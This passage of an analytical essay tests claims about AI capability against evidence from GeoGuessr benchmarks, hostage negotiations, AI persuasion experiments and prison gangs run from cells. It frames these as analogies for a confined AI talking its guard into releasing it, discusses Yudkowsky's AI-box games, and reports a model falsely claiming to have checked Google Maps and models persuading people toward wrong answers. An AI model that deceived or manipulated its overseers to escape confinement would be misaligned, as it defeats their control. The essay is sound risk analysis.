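| Diao | 96.7% | as above |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% | 40.2 |
| Santanam | 90.0% | as above |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.4% | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 58.4% | 24.0 |

Talreja and colleagues conclude that the best humans still outperform AI models, contrary to the claim made for PIGEON, but that the difference is small and probably depends on the set-up. Two of the Gemini models did slightly better than Santanam, who ranks in the top 0.01% of players.

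Even these small differences are uncertain. The players' percentages match whole numbers of pictures out of 150, and the models' percentages match whole numbers out of 500, so the two groups were probably not scored on the same set. The players also sometimes used the game's compass, which the models did not have. Every model got the same prompt, and some might have done better with a different one.

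The explanation scores also need careful interpretation, since a model could lose points for citing a real clue that the expert had left out. A language model compared each point in one explanation with all the points in an expert's, and then did the reverse. The players scored only 56.7 against one another, because two people can identify a place from different clues. As a baseline, the researchers gave a language model the city and country but no picture, and had it make up the evidence. It scored 18.1, not far below Llama, which had seen the pictures.

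The models also made plain mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a roadside post in Czechia as the standard German design, and it placed an Indian farm track next to a particular sugar factory in Egypt. It correctly identified the country of a Ukrainian village but claimed to have confirmed the spot on Google Maps, which it could not use. Models often overlooked small details that the experts used, such as distant snow poles. Talreja and colleagues suspect that models lose some of this detail when they compress the image.

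GPT-4.1 had the highest explanation score of any model but named the right country much less often than Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that explaining a guess well and guessing correctly are separate skills. Hays believes that the models recognise a place for many reasons at once and then produce evidence to support their answer, some of it true and some invented. Experts may also write down their reasons after recognising a place instantly, but readers can at least check those reasons against the picture.

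### Six difficult photographs

This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from a model's own account how it found a place, as Scott Alexander did in 2025. The journalist Kelsey Piper had reported that OpenAI's o3 identified the exact California beach in one of her photographs. Some readers suspected that it had used hidden location data or remembered where she lived. Alexander tested o3 for Astral Codex Ten with Piper's long prompt, whose instructions included considering two hypotheses until the end. He used one picture from Street View and unpublished photographs of his own. He took screenshots to remove the hidden data, and flipped the pictures left to right to make them harder to match with Street View.

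| Picture | True location | o3's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless plain | Near the Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, but a point about 110 miles away |
| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | A few miles north of Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km |
| Student's dorm room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, as a typical example |
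| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
| Close-up of brown river water | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | The Ganges, with the Mekong fourth |
| House with the same lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The guess for the plain would have earned about 4,440 points under GeoGuessr's scoring rule. Some of the misses were also reasonable. When Alexander told o3 that the river picture was from 2008, it made the Mekong its top guess, but chose a stretch near Phnom Penh, in Cambodia. It correctly dated the dorm room to between 2000 and 2007. Alexander looked up the Minnesota street that o3 had suggested for his old house and found it uncannily like his former neighbourhood.

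Alexander's impression was that o3 used cues humans can follow, but the model's explanations are only weak evidence for this, given what Hays and his colleagues later found. Alexander also thought that o3 had settled on the Texas plain too quickly. The pattern of hits and misses is better evidence. The model failed on the lawn and the dorm room, which could have been in many places. If it had been reading hidden location data, it should have got those right too. Still, six pictures are very few, and the model's success with the rocks in Nepal remains astonishing.

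The GeoGuessr player Sam Patterson also played against o3 and lost narrowly. A few people who tried the same pictures beat its score, which suggests that o3 was near the top of the human range and not far beyond it. Alexander was unconvinced because Patterson had not used Piper's prompt, and because about half of the pictures showed place names, so small differences in score meant little. He also doubted that any human could have located the beach or the rocks.

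Experienced players commented on Astral Codex Ten that Alexander was underestimating what trained people can do. He replied that his point was about common sense, and that since he had been completely wrong about what was possible in GeoGuessr, he could hardly be certain about the limits of other things. This is a good reason to be less confident about what is impossible, but it doesn't help predict which seemingly impossible feats a future system will manage.

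### Recognising a place and exploring it

GeoGuesser Bench, which Mao and colleagues published in November 2026, tests 23 vision-language models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The models work as agents that can turn the camera, zoom in and move from one panorama to the next. The test includes 42 rounds from the finals of the 2023 and 2024 world championships and uses the finalists' guesses in those rounds as a human reference.

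The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points. The better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770. A single guess would earn these scores at 207 km and 70 km from the target, but those distances are not the average errors, because the score does not fall linearly with distance.

The finalists had one minute per round and a map to click on, while the agents had up to 40 steps but had to give coordinates without a map. The human figure is higher than a single expert's would be because it uses the better of two guesses.

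The agents lost many of their points by not answering. Across all 23 models, 45.7% of the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the agent ran out of steps or declined to guess. Claude Fable 5 averaged 2,821 points over all 42 rounds, but 4,937 over the 24 it answered. That is above the finalists' average, though those 24 may have been easier than the rest. When the researchers removed the ability to move, Opus 4.8 rose to 4,646, which cut its gap to the finalists by more than two thirds. I think these results show that the best models are close to the best players, though I wouldn't try to say exactly how close. Casapu told Georgia Tech that perhaps only a handful of players can still beat some of the top models, and that soon there may be none.

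The championship rounds were broadcast publicly, so the models could have learned the answers in training. But the researchers also tested the models on 80 new locations. The models ranked in almost the same order, and 19 of the 23 scored higher than they had on the championship rounds. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for their success.

Newer models are not always better at this. The investigative group Bellingcat tried various models on a photograph of the Dutch beach town of Noordwijk. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reports that two versions of GPT-5 placed it in France, further off than earlier models had been. Only Google's AI Mode got it right.

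GeoGuesser Bench also includes tasks in which the agent must find, read or count something that is out of view at the start. The best models got 35% of these right. Mao and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, so there is no human score to compare this with. Across the 23 models, skill at naming coordinates had a correlation of 0.39 with success at finding things, but with so few models the true figure could be from about zero to 0.69. GPT-5.4 came third on the 80 new locations but tied for 18th at finding objects, where it usually stopped after about ten steps.

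The agents that were best at naming coordinates averaged at most about three moves per round and could usually recognise the place from where they stood. In another task, an agent starts in the back parking lot of an apartment building and has to count the building's separate third-floor patios. It must find its way around the building and remember which patios it has already counted, and knowing what country it is in does not help.

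## What do hostage negotiations and persuasion experiments show about the power of talk?

A hostage negotiator, unlike a GeoGuessr player studying a fixed picture, deals with a person who can lie, hang up or start shooting. Success depends on what that person decides. Expertium uses Chris Voss's negotiation during a bank robbery to suggest that an AI might turn a hostile person cooperative "within minutes, after a little chit-chat". Police records and controlled experiments both bear on that suggestion, but they measure very different things.

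### The bank in Brooklyn

One morning in 1993, robbers tried to enter a Chase Manhattan branch in Park Slope, Brooklyn, as three employees were preparing to open it. The alarm went off and the police surrounded the building. In *Case Study*, a lesson from his online negotiation course, Voss plays a television report from the scene, five and a half hours into the siege. The reporter says the siege began at about 8:30 and describes hundreds of officers, four closed city blocks, a tactical squad and a helicopter. By then, the FBI and the New York police had made contact with the robbers, and the three employees were thought to be unharmed.

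This much does not depend on Voss's memory. But the report came out while the siege was still under way, so it doesn't cover how the siege ended or why. The lesson also includes recordings of the telephone calls, which are much better evidence of what was said than memory is, although Voss supplies the commentary.

The robber would not give his name, so the police called him Billy. Voss, the second negotiator on the line, introduced himself as Chris and said that the first negotiator was gone and that Billy would be talking to him from now on. He let his voice fall at the end of each phrase, a manner he calls the "late night FM DJ voice". Voss thinks the change rattled Billy, who then put a hostage on the telephone just long enough to prove that she was alive. Voss admires this as a good negotiating move, since it gave the police something without raising the threat.

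*FBI Hostage Negotiator Outsmarts Armed Robbers* adds the ending, as Hague's wife heard it from Voss. In this version, a police lieutenant replaced the first negotiator with Voss after hours without progress and told him to end each call himself rather than let the robber do it. The FBI traced the getaway van, and Voss unsettled one of the robbers by using his real name. Finally, he pointed out that they had hurt nobody and taken no money, so their punishment would be light if they stopped now.

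The claim that these techniques produced the surrender therefore comes from the man who used them. The techniques may well have helped, but the robbers also spent the day surrounded by armed police, who had identified one of them. The surrender took much longer than a few minutes, and we can't test whether a less gifted speaker would have achieved it too.

### How negotiators work

The NYPD set up the first hostage negotiation team after several disasters in the early 1970s in which the authorities had improvised, according to the department's *Talk to Me*. These included the Attica prison riot, the Brooklyn bank robbery that inspired the film *Dog Day Afternoon*, and the attack on the Munich Olympics.

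Negotiators now learn a method. Wilson (2024), in *Hostage negotiations*, names the Behavioral Change Stairway, a model from the FBI's Crisis Negotiation Unit, as one of the main strategies. It has five steps, which negotiators are supposed to climb in order:

1. Active listening: the negotiator shows that the person has been heard.
2. Empathy: the negotiator works out how the situation looks and feels from inside, and says so.
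3. Rapport: the person begins to trust the negotiator.
4. Influence: the negotiator suggests ways out.
5. Behavioural change: the person acts on a suggestion, perhaps by surrendering.

The listening techniques are simple. In mirroring, the negotiator repeats the last few words the other person said. If a robber demands a car, the negotiator asks, "A car?", and the robber usually explains. In labelling, the negotiator names a feeling as a guess, for example "It seems like something's bothering you". Voss told SpyCast's *The FBI Hostage Negotiator* (2024) that a label is a hypothesis, and that the speaker must be willing to be corrected. Even a wrong guess is useful, because the negotiator learns from the other person's correction.

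The order matters because someone who has just started a siege without planning to is in no state to weigh proposals. Dominick Misino, a retired New York detective who teaches negotiation, told Law Enforcement Technology (2006) that hostage-taking is generally impulsive and unplanned. A slow conversation gives the hostage-taker time to calm down and get tired, and it gives the police time to trace a van.

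Negotiators also work in teams. In Hague's version, Voss began the siege passing notes to the first negotiator and helping to analyse the calls. He told SpyCast that he never changed a technique at the FBI without first trying the idea on his colleagues. One of his favourite techniques came from a drug dealer whose girlfriend a rival had kidnapped. While FBI agents in Pittsburgh were riding with him, the dealer asked the kidnapper by phone how he could know she was alive. After a long silence, the kidnapper offered to put her on the line. The FBI had normally asked for a fact that only the hostage would know, and Voss saw that the untrained man's question worked better.

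He then made it standard practice, and the next case shows how hard it is to judge a method from its results. In Ecuador, a hostage's wife asked her husband's kidnappers the new question, but they never put him on the telephone. After about 28 days, he escaped by climbing out of a hut window at two in the morning during a rainstorm. Voss gives his process part of the credit because the kidnappers had begun to treat the hostage with respect. That's possible, but the escape is weak evidence that the technique works.

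The police outside are also part of the method. McGowan's dissertation on New York's siege files, *Context, Containment and Conversation Model*, has containment in its title beside conversation. In a siege reported by the Los Angeles Times (2002), the talk worked partly as a distraction. A man holding hostages in a bank spent the afternoon on the telephone, trying to trade them. Meanwhile, sheriff's deputies held up signs telling the hostages to leave through a window they had opened in a back room. Six got out that way, and another ran out of the front door. The man later walked out and surrendered.

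### What surrender costs a robber

One objection to the Voss example is that surrender was already in the robbers' interest. A table with invented numbers can test this. Suppose a surrounded robber would otherwise have 40 years of freedom ahead of him. He loses all 40 if he dies or gets a life sentence, ten if he surrenders promptly, and 25 if he is caught after running with a hostage. The last figure is high because American law punishes taking a hostage along heavily. Keller Law Offices' *Bank robbers beware* describes a federal minimum sentence of ten years for forcing someone to come along during a bank robbery or escape, which the Supreme Court applied to a man who had moved a woman nine feet.

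The table compares a robber who judges the odds correctly with one who is frightened and hopes for a getaway car.

| Option | Realistic odds | Years lost | Frightened robber's odds | Years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender now | Police do not shoot | 10 | 50% chance that police shoot him on the way out | 25 |
| Demand a car, and surrender if none comes | No car, and a 5% chance of dying in a police assault | 11.5 | 50% chance of a car and escape | 12.5 |
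| Run with a hostage | 5% escape, 35% death, 60% capture | 29 | 40% escape, 30% death, 30% capture | 19.5 |
| Shoot a hostage | Death or life in prison | 40 | The same | 40 |

The frightened robber's figure for surrender, for instance, is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25.

The objection is right if the robber judges his odds realistically, since surrender is then his best option. A frightened robber wants the same things but holds out because he misjudges the odds. The negotiator therefore needs to change only the robber's beliefs, not his goals.

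This example may also explain the order of the stairway. Suppose the negotiator begins by convincing the robber that no car will ever come. Demanding one now leads only to surrender, and he still expects to lose 25 years if he surrenders. Running with a hostage, with an expected loss of 19.5 years, becomes his best option, so telling him the truth has made the siege more dangerous. If the negotiator first earns enough trust to lower his estimate of the chance of being shot from 50% to 10%, he expects to lose only 13 years by surrendering, which is better than running. In this example, that estimate has to fall below about 32% before it is safe to convince him that no car will come.

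So the negotiator's skill matters, and a clumsy negotiator could get people killed. But the facts also support the negotiator's case. Voss's closing argument, in Hague's version, was true: nobody was hurt, and the robbers would be better off stopping there.

This reasoning fails when the hostage-taker does not mind dying or never meant to trade. An article in the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin (1991) covers such high-risk cases, in which the captives are the intended victims rather than bargaining chips. A few months later, gunmen took about thirty people hostage in a Sacramento electronics shop. After eight hours, the sheriff concluded that they were about to shoot the hostages one at a time and sent in his deputies. Three hostages and three gunmen died (*3 Hostages, 3 Gunmen Die in Sacramento Store Siege*, Los Angeles Times, 1991). Voss has also lost hostages. He told SpyCast about a kidnapping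 in the Philippines in which soldiers attacked an Abu Sayyaf camp without knowing that hostages were there. Two of the last three hostages were killed.

### How often sieges end peacefully

Most sieges end without bloodshed, regardless of who negotiates. The largest collection of cases is the FBI's Hostage and Barricade Database System, which held more than 9,000 incidents by 2020. In Lipetsker's 2004 analysis of it, 58.5% of incidents ended by negotiation or surrender, and the person at the centre of the siege died by suicide in 6.4%. Police forces choose which incidents to report, so these percentages may not represent all sieges.

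Two English police forces, Norfolk and Suffolk, recorded 166 negotiator call-outs in 2015 and 2016. The person at the centre was unhurt in 149 (98.7%) of the 151 call-outs with a known outcome, but only eleven of the 166 involved hostages or other victims. By far the most common type, at 44%, was a person threatening suicide or self-harm. Most of these people were driven by distress and had no practical demand to make, so the 98.7% figure is weak evidence of how well negotiation works with armed robbers.

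| How the call-out ended | Number | Share of 166 |
|---|---|---|
| By negotiation | 85 | 51.2% |
| Surrender without negotiation | 46 | 27.7% |
| Action by armed officers | 12 | 7.2% |
| Action by other police units | 6 | 3.6% |
| Other or not recorded | 17 | 10.2% |

For every two people who gave up through negotiation (first row), about one gave up without it (second row). Some of those in the first row would presumably have given up even if nobody had talked to them, though we cannot tell from the records how many.

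The same records give reason to doubt that being unable to see the robbers' faces made Voss's feat more remarkable. Negotiators in the two counties gave the telephone an average effectiveness rating of 4.67, slightly above the 4.47 for talking face to face and well above the 2.77 for text messages. Officers may have used text mainly with people who refused to speak, which would make it look less effective than it is. Even so, the low rating matters here because text is the channel usually proposed for a confined AI.

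Circumstances also predict a good deal about how a siege ends. Neller and Healy (2021), in *Situational Predictors of Negotiation and Violence in Hostage and Barricade Incidents*, analysed 7,216 incidents from the FBI's database. They used some of the cases to find features associated with a negotiated ending or with violence, and combined these into two scoring tools. The tools predicted outcomes acceptably well in three further sets of cases. This suggests that the outcome depends partly on the kind of siege, before the negotiator's skill comes into it.

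### Are negotiators unusual people?

If talking people down required a rare kind of mind, we might expect negotiators to stand out from other police officers. In *The Emotionally Intelligent Officer*, Grubb, Brown and Hall gave questionnaires to 117 British negotiators, 118 officers without negotiator training and 203 university students. One measured how people make decisions, such as by reasoning, following hunches or putting decisions off. Another measured emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise and manage one's own feelings and other people's.

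Both groups of officers scored higher than the students on emotional intelligence and were less inclined to avoid decisions, but the negotiators had no distinct profile. *Personality traits and coping styles in UK police officers*, by Grubb, Brown and Hall, compared the same numbers of people on personality and ways of coping with stress. The thesis behind this research, *An exploratory mixed-methodological analysis of police hostage and crisis negotiation*, also rejected the idea of a special negotiator type.

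A comparison of two groups this size would usually detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations but could easily miss one of 0.2. The questionnaires were also not IQ tests, and the comparison was not between brilliant negotiators and mediocre ones. Voss might be exceptional in some way that an average over 117 people would hide. The results do suggest that ordinary officers can learn the job, which fits the simplicity of the techniques.

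### What a conversation with an AI does to an opinion

Unlike sieges, experiments on AI persuasion have control groups. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had 19 language models argue with nearly 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, then chatted, typically for about nine minutes, with a model meant to change their opinion. The models shifted opinions by roughly nine points on average, compared with people who had not seen the arguments.

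The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by about 16 points, and by about 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. That is a large shift for one conversation, but it falls short of a conversion. Someone who starts at 20 and moves 26 points ends at 46, still slightly against. When researchers followed up with some participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

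Changing people's views of a candidate in a close election is harder. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 American election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters less than two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, where attitudes may have been less fixed, similar conversations moved opposing voters by around ten points.

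The most durable result comes from conspiracy believers, whom many would have given up trying to persuade. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to explain their evidence, and had GPT-4 Turbo answer it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later, though most participants still believed it to some degree. The model had answered the particular evidence each of them found convincing, which few friends or relatives could do.

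In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI is better at persuasion than people are, in an experiment with 1,242 Americans. Some took a quiz for money while a partner in a chat window pushed them towards a right or a wrong answer. The partner was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who could earn a bonus for persuading well. Quiz takers went along with the model 67.5% of the time and with the humans 59.9%. The model's lead was larger, about ten percentage points, when it argued for wrong answers. Its lead narrowed as the quiz went on.

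The human persuaders had a financial incentive but were not trained negotiators or salespeople, so the experiment shows a model beating motivated amateurs. The quiz takers also had little reason to resist, since they often did not know the answer and had no stake in any particular one.

### What makes a model more persuasive

If persuasion grew steadily with intelligence, we should expect much larger models to persuade much more. Hackenburg and colleagues compared several possible causes:

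| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | About 1.6 points more |
| Tailoring the arguments to the individual | Less than one point more |
| A conversation in place of a written message | 41% to 52% more |
| The best instructions in place of basic ones | Up to 27% more |
| Further training aimed at persuasion | Up to 51% more |

In the first row, persuasiveness grows slowly, by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. If that trend continued, ten more points would take about two million times as much computing power. Yet two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released some months apart, differed in persuasiveness by more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. Further training for persuasion also made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as the earlier version. Anyone with modest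 means could therefore have a persuasive model, which is a different worry from superintelligence.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) found the same levelling off in written messages. Hackenburg and colleagues gave nearly 26,000 Americans messages from 24 language models of very different sizes. Larger models were more persuasive mainly because their messages were coherent and stayed on topic. The best models already did this almost perfectly, so improving on this further could add little.

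Packing a conversation with information did make models more persuasive. The most effective instructions told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, and models were generally more persuasive in the conditions where they made more checkable claims. When Lin and colleagues told a model not to use facts, it became much less persuasive. The models' persuasiveness seems to come more from knowing and presenting a lot of information than from any hypnotic power over people.

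In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Hackenburg and colleagues did not show that falsehoods persuade better. A model that has to produce more claims may make more of them up. Either way, a listener who checked the claims would have been harder to persuade, but few people can check twenty claims in nine minutes.

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and far stronger ones have since come out. Persuasiveness rose slowly with model size, but this is only weak evidence that future improvement will be gradual. The trend comes from models trained in broadly similar ways and judged on a single conversation, so it can't rule out larger gains from a system that plans over months, remembers every exchange and learns which approach works on a particular person. Hackenburg and colleagues' results also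 show that a change in training can matter more than size.

### From an opinion to an open door

Neither the experiments nor the sieges show somebody turning a hostile person cooperative within minutes by talk alone. In the experiments, a model can shift a participant's rating on a slider in nine minutes, but the participants have agreed to talk, are being paid, and lose nothing by changing their rating. A siege can end with a far greater change, an armed man walking out to be arrested, but this takes hours and there are several hundred police officers outside.

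The robber in Brooklyn benefited from giving in, but a guard who let a confined AI out would be breaking the rules and perhaps risking everyone's life. The guard could also leave the room, which no robber could do. If anything, the AI would be in the robbers' place, surrounded and able only to talk, and the robbers in Brooklyn lost. To get out, the AI would have to make the guard believe something false or change what the guard wanted. The quiz experiment shows that models can make people believe something false when the stakes are low.

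The closest thing to a direct test is a role-play that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2002. In a text chat, he played a confined AI trying to persuade its guard to release it. The guard was played by a volunteer who was sure that no AI could talk its way out. The guard had to keep talking for at least two hours and won a small sum by refusing to release the AI. Yudkowsky won the first two games. He later played three more for much higher stakes, won one and lost two, and then stopped.

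Yudkowsky won three of five games, which is striking because his opponents had bet that they would refuse. But the guards knew that no real AI would escape, and they were not allowed to walk away. Yudkowsky has never published the conversations, so nobody else can tell whether the arguments that won would also persuade someone guarding a real AI.

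## How do prisoners keep control of criminal organisations?

In Yudkowsky's role-play, a guard who opened the door gave up a small prize. But at the Mexican prison that held Joaquín Guzmán in the 1990s, the head of security made money by bending the rules, and he later joined Guzmán's cartel. Expertium claims that Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison, as a warning against relying on a "box". Guzmán clearly had influence from his cell, but how much of the business he directed himself is less clear.

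### Guzmán in Mexican custody

Guzmán was imprisoned in Mexico three times. He was first held from 1993 until January 2001, when he escaped from Puente Grande, a maximum-security prison in Jalisco. He was held again from February 2014 until he escaped in July 2015, and then from January 2016 until Mexico extradited him to the United States a year later. The story that he ran his empire from a cell is mainly about the first imprisonment.

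American prosecutors make the boldest claim. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2017), they wrote that Guzmán kept expanding his business, managing it from inside prison while his brother handled matters outside. Two months later, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant’s Motion to Vacate or Modify* (2017), they added that he had led the cartel through relatives, lawyers and others. But they were asking a judge first to detain him and then to keep him isolated, and their concrete examples are in filings the public cannot read.

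An earlier official account gives the brother a larger part. In a February 1997 note published by PBS (1997), the US Drug Enforcement Administration said that prison had not seriously affected the organisation because Arturo Guzmán "has assumed the leadership role". But when police caught Arturo in 2001, the analyst Jorge Chabat told the Los Angeles Times (*Kingpin's Brother Captured*) that he was no higher than a mid-level trafficker. If Chabat was right, somebody else was making the big decisions, possibly Guzmán himself or his partners.

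Guzmán's most important partner, Ismael Zambada, was free the whole time. In *United States v. Ismael Zambada García, et al* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), prosecutors describe him as a co-founder of the Sinaloa Cartel and one of its principal leaders from the late 1980s until 2024. His son Vicente testified at Guzmán's trial that after the 2001 escape, Zambada offered Guzmán a large cut of his cocaine shipments to help him financially (UPI, 2019). If Guzmán had been running a flourishing empire from his cell, he should not have needed much help. The prosecutors also wrote that Guzmán began reshaping the business into the modern cartel after he got out.

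The bribery is much better documented. Dámaso López, the former security chief, told the jury that he and other officials had taken bribes. According to Mexico News Daily's *Prison’s former security chief recalls El Chapo’s perks and bribes*, Guzmán got new shoes, a mobile phone and secret visits from his wife, brother and brother-in-law. López got at least $10,000, a house worth 1.5 million pesos and help with his son's medical bills. When López resigned in 2000, Guzmán asked him to speak to his successor so that the privileges would continue.

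Some of the money came from outside. InSight Crime, which investigates crime in Latin America, reports that the traffickers Arturo and Héctor Beltrán Leyva regularly brought Guzmán suitcases of cash to buy influence in the prison. López had reason to slant his account, since he was serving a life sentence and hoping to reduce it. He also denied any part in the escape and blamed a single guard, while prosecutors spoke of several corrupt officials. But he was admitting to his own crimes, and the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of other trial evidence also included payments to prison guards.

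The public evidence shows that Guzmán had the means to give orders in the 1990s. He had a telephone, and he met the brother who was managing the business. It would be surprising if they never discussed it. The evidence does not show how many decisions he made, or whether anyone would have decided differently without him.

Guzmán's second imprisonment is a stronger example, because many people who could have abandoned him spent a good deal of money and more than a year getting him out. His workers dug a tunnel from a house more than a mile away to the shower in his cell. American prosecutors later said that his wife, Emma Coronel, had carried messages for him and helped to plan the escape. In 2021, she pleaded guilty to helping the cartel.

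### Why people outside obey

Guzmán could rely on relatives and old partners, but some prisoners control people who have never met them. The Mexican Mafia, a prison gang in southern California, has perhaps 150 to 300 full members. Legal Insurrection's *An Odd Case in Governance* (2011) quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok's summary of research by David Skarbek, who found that the gang taxes hundreds of street gangs, many larger than itself, at 10% to 30% of their revenue.

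In *Counterproductive Punishment*, Lessing (2016) suggests that people on the street pay prison gangs because they expect to be imprisoned themselves. A Los Angeles sheriff's sergeant had testified that gangsters know "eventually they'll end up in prison", where the Mexican Mafia can punish anyone who disobeyed it outside. A former drug boss in Rio de Janeiro told Lessing much the same. The police and the courts therefore help the gang collect its debts by putting debtors where it can punish them.

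Lessing, a political scientist, turns this into a model. A street dealer can obey the gang or defy it. If he obeys, he pays a tax, and the gang will look after him if he goes to prison. If he defies it, he keeps the money but serves any sentence without protection, and the gang punishes him as well. The highest tax the gang can charge is the one that makes both choices equally bad. In the simplest case, paying does not change the dealer's profits or his chance of arrest, and the gang cannot reach him outside. The highest tax is then:

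T = p × (j − h + g)

Here p is the dealer's chance of going to prison, j is how much he would suffer there without the gang's help, h is how much he would suffer with it, and g is the gang's extra punishment for defiance. The following numbers are invented:

| Situation | p | j | h | g | Highest tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer who will probably be jailed | 60% | 100 | 40 | 50 | 66 |
| Dealer who will probably stay free | 10% | 100 | 40 | 50 | 11 |
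| Sentences twice as harsh | 60% | 200 | 80 | 50 | 102 |
| Prison where the gang can neither help nor punish | 60% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the state has doubled the harshness of prison, so the gang can demand more for making it bearable. Lessing adds a condition for risky orders. If carrying out an order doubles the dealer's chance of prison, harsher sentences strengthen the gang only if its help cuts his suffering by more than half.

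The leader's intelligence is not part of the formula, and anyone who inherits control of the prison also inherits the power to tax criminals on the street. A founder has to win that control first, though, and Lessing suggests that founders learn to organise by living alongside people who already know how. The Comando Vermelho, a Brazilian prison gang, learned its methods from left-wing political prisoners whom the military dictatorship had housed with common criminals.

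The setting matters too. Skarbek told Asterisk (*Why We Have Prison Gangs*) that California had prisons for more than a century before it had prison gangs. Those prisons presumably held some clever and ruthless people all along, so a lack of talent probably doesn't explain the delay. *Covenants without the Sword?*, which compares prisons in several countries, argues that inmates create their own institutions where official control is insufficient, and that they are more likely to form gangs where the prison population is large or mixed.

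Criminal business inside prison is also not especially rare. *The prison firm* (Gooch and Treadwell, 2024) cites an estimate by the prison service of England and Wales that one in five organised crime groups was operating within prison. That figure includes trade inside prison as well as any control over events outside, but it gives little reason to think that the business requires someone like Guzmán.

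### The PCC's account books

The best evidence of control from prison comes from Brazil. A handful of inmates in São Paulo founded the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC) in 1993, and by 2018 it had about 29,000 members. *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance* (Lessing and Denyer Willis, 2019) analyses hundreds of the PCC's internal documents, which police seized in 2012 when they arrested a PCC bookkeeper and a disciplinary officer.

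The PCC's highest committee, which Lessing and Denyer Willis call Central Management, consists mostly of leaders housed together in one prison. In one of the files, the committee orders every member with an overdue drug debt to pay by 20 February 2012 or be suspended automatically, without first being visited by a local official. In another, it approves a plan to lend money and weapons to members just out of prison. The public evidence on Guzmán's years in Puente Grande lacks documented instructions like these from prisoners to people outside.

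The orders worked without much violence. In upstate São Paulo, the PCC supplied drugs on credit to about 500 dealers in 89 municipalities. It bought crack for 6,500 reais a kilogram and charged dealers 8,500, so it could lose up to 23.5% of what they owed and still break even. Lessing and Denyer Willis estimate that between 14% and 27% went unpaid, with most of their estimates below the break-even point. Yet of the 203 punishments in the files, only one, an execution, was violent. Most were suspensions of 15 to 20 days.

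Even a short suspension hurts because the PCC keeps a file of each member's past offences, which other criminals can check before they work with him. The organisation also gives members reasons to stay. It spent about 85,000 reais a month on transport for families visiting distant prisons, compared with about 20,000 on ordinary costs such as telephones and couriers.

The files cover less than a year in one region, and the PCC may have left some violent punishments out of them. It had also killed its rivals while taking control of the prisons, so a dealer who received a mild suspension knew the organisation was capable of killing. In 2006 it launched attacks across São Paulo and riots in more than 90 prisons at the same time. The attacks stopped only after officials met its leader, Marcola, in person.

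Marcola is a good candidate for an exceptional mind, and he used his position to make the organisation less dependent on him. Under the founders, a few men gave orders and everyone else obeyed. After taking over in 2002, Marcola replaced this with fixed posts that members rotate through, and encouraged open discussion at every level. A new bookkeeper or disciplinary officer can take over the files and apply the same rules. Running these arrangements takes much less ability than designing them did.

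### The same leaders under stricter rules

Comparing the same leader in different prisons is one way to separate his ability from his surroundings. Guzmán's detention in the United States in 2017 allows such a comparison. Under special rules approved by the Attorney General, the authorities restricted his letters, telephone calls, visitors and contact with the press. His lawyers had to promise in writing not to carry messages for him, and prosecutors refused to let Coronel visit. In a letter to the judge in *United States v. Joaquin Archivaldo Guzman Loera* (2017), his lawyers called the conditions "draconian" and complained of solitary confinement and complete isolation from his family.

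According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Guzmán's legal team visited him on all but five days in the first two months, for an average of more than 21 hours a week. The rules allowed these visits but controlled who could talk to him and what they could pass on. Guzmán had previously recruited a Mexican security chief, but he has not escaped this time.

The cartel carried on, with Zambada still one of its leaders and Guzmán's son Ovidio succeeding his father as another, according to ICE's *Ovidio Guzman Lopez — son of El Chapo and head of Sinaloa Cartel* (2025). In July 2024 another son, Joaquín Guzmán López, had armed men seize Zambada, drug him and fly him to the United States, according to prosecutors at a hearing covered by Michigan Public (2025). The sons' followers and Zambada's then went to war. It is not publicly known whether Guzmán got any orders out of prison in those years.

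The business later survived when Guzmán was almost completely cut off, so its survival in the 1990s is poor evidence that he was running it then.

Italy has tried strict isolation on many more prisoners. In 1992, after the Sicilian Mafia murdered the judge Giovanni Falcone, the state extended the Article 41-bis regime to mafia bosses to stop them from giving orders from prison. The Mafia bombed Florence, Rome and Milan the following year, partly to make the state relax these conditions, which suggests that the bosses found them a serious obstacle. Some prisoners have still got messages out.

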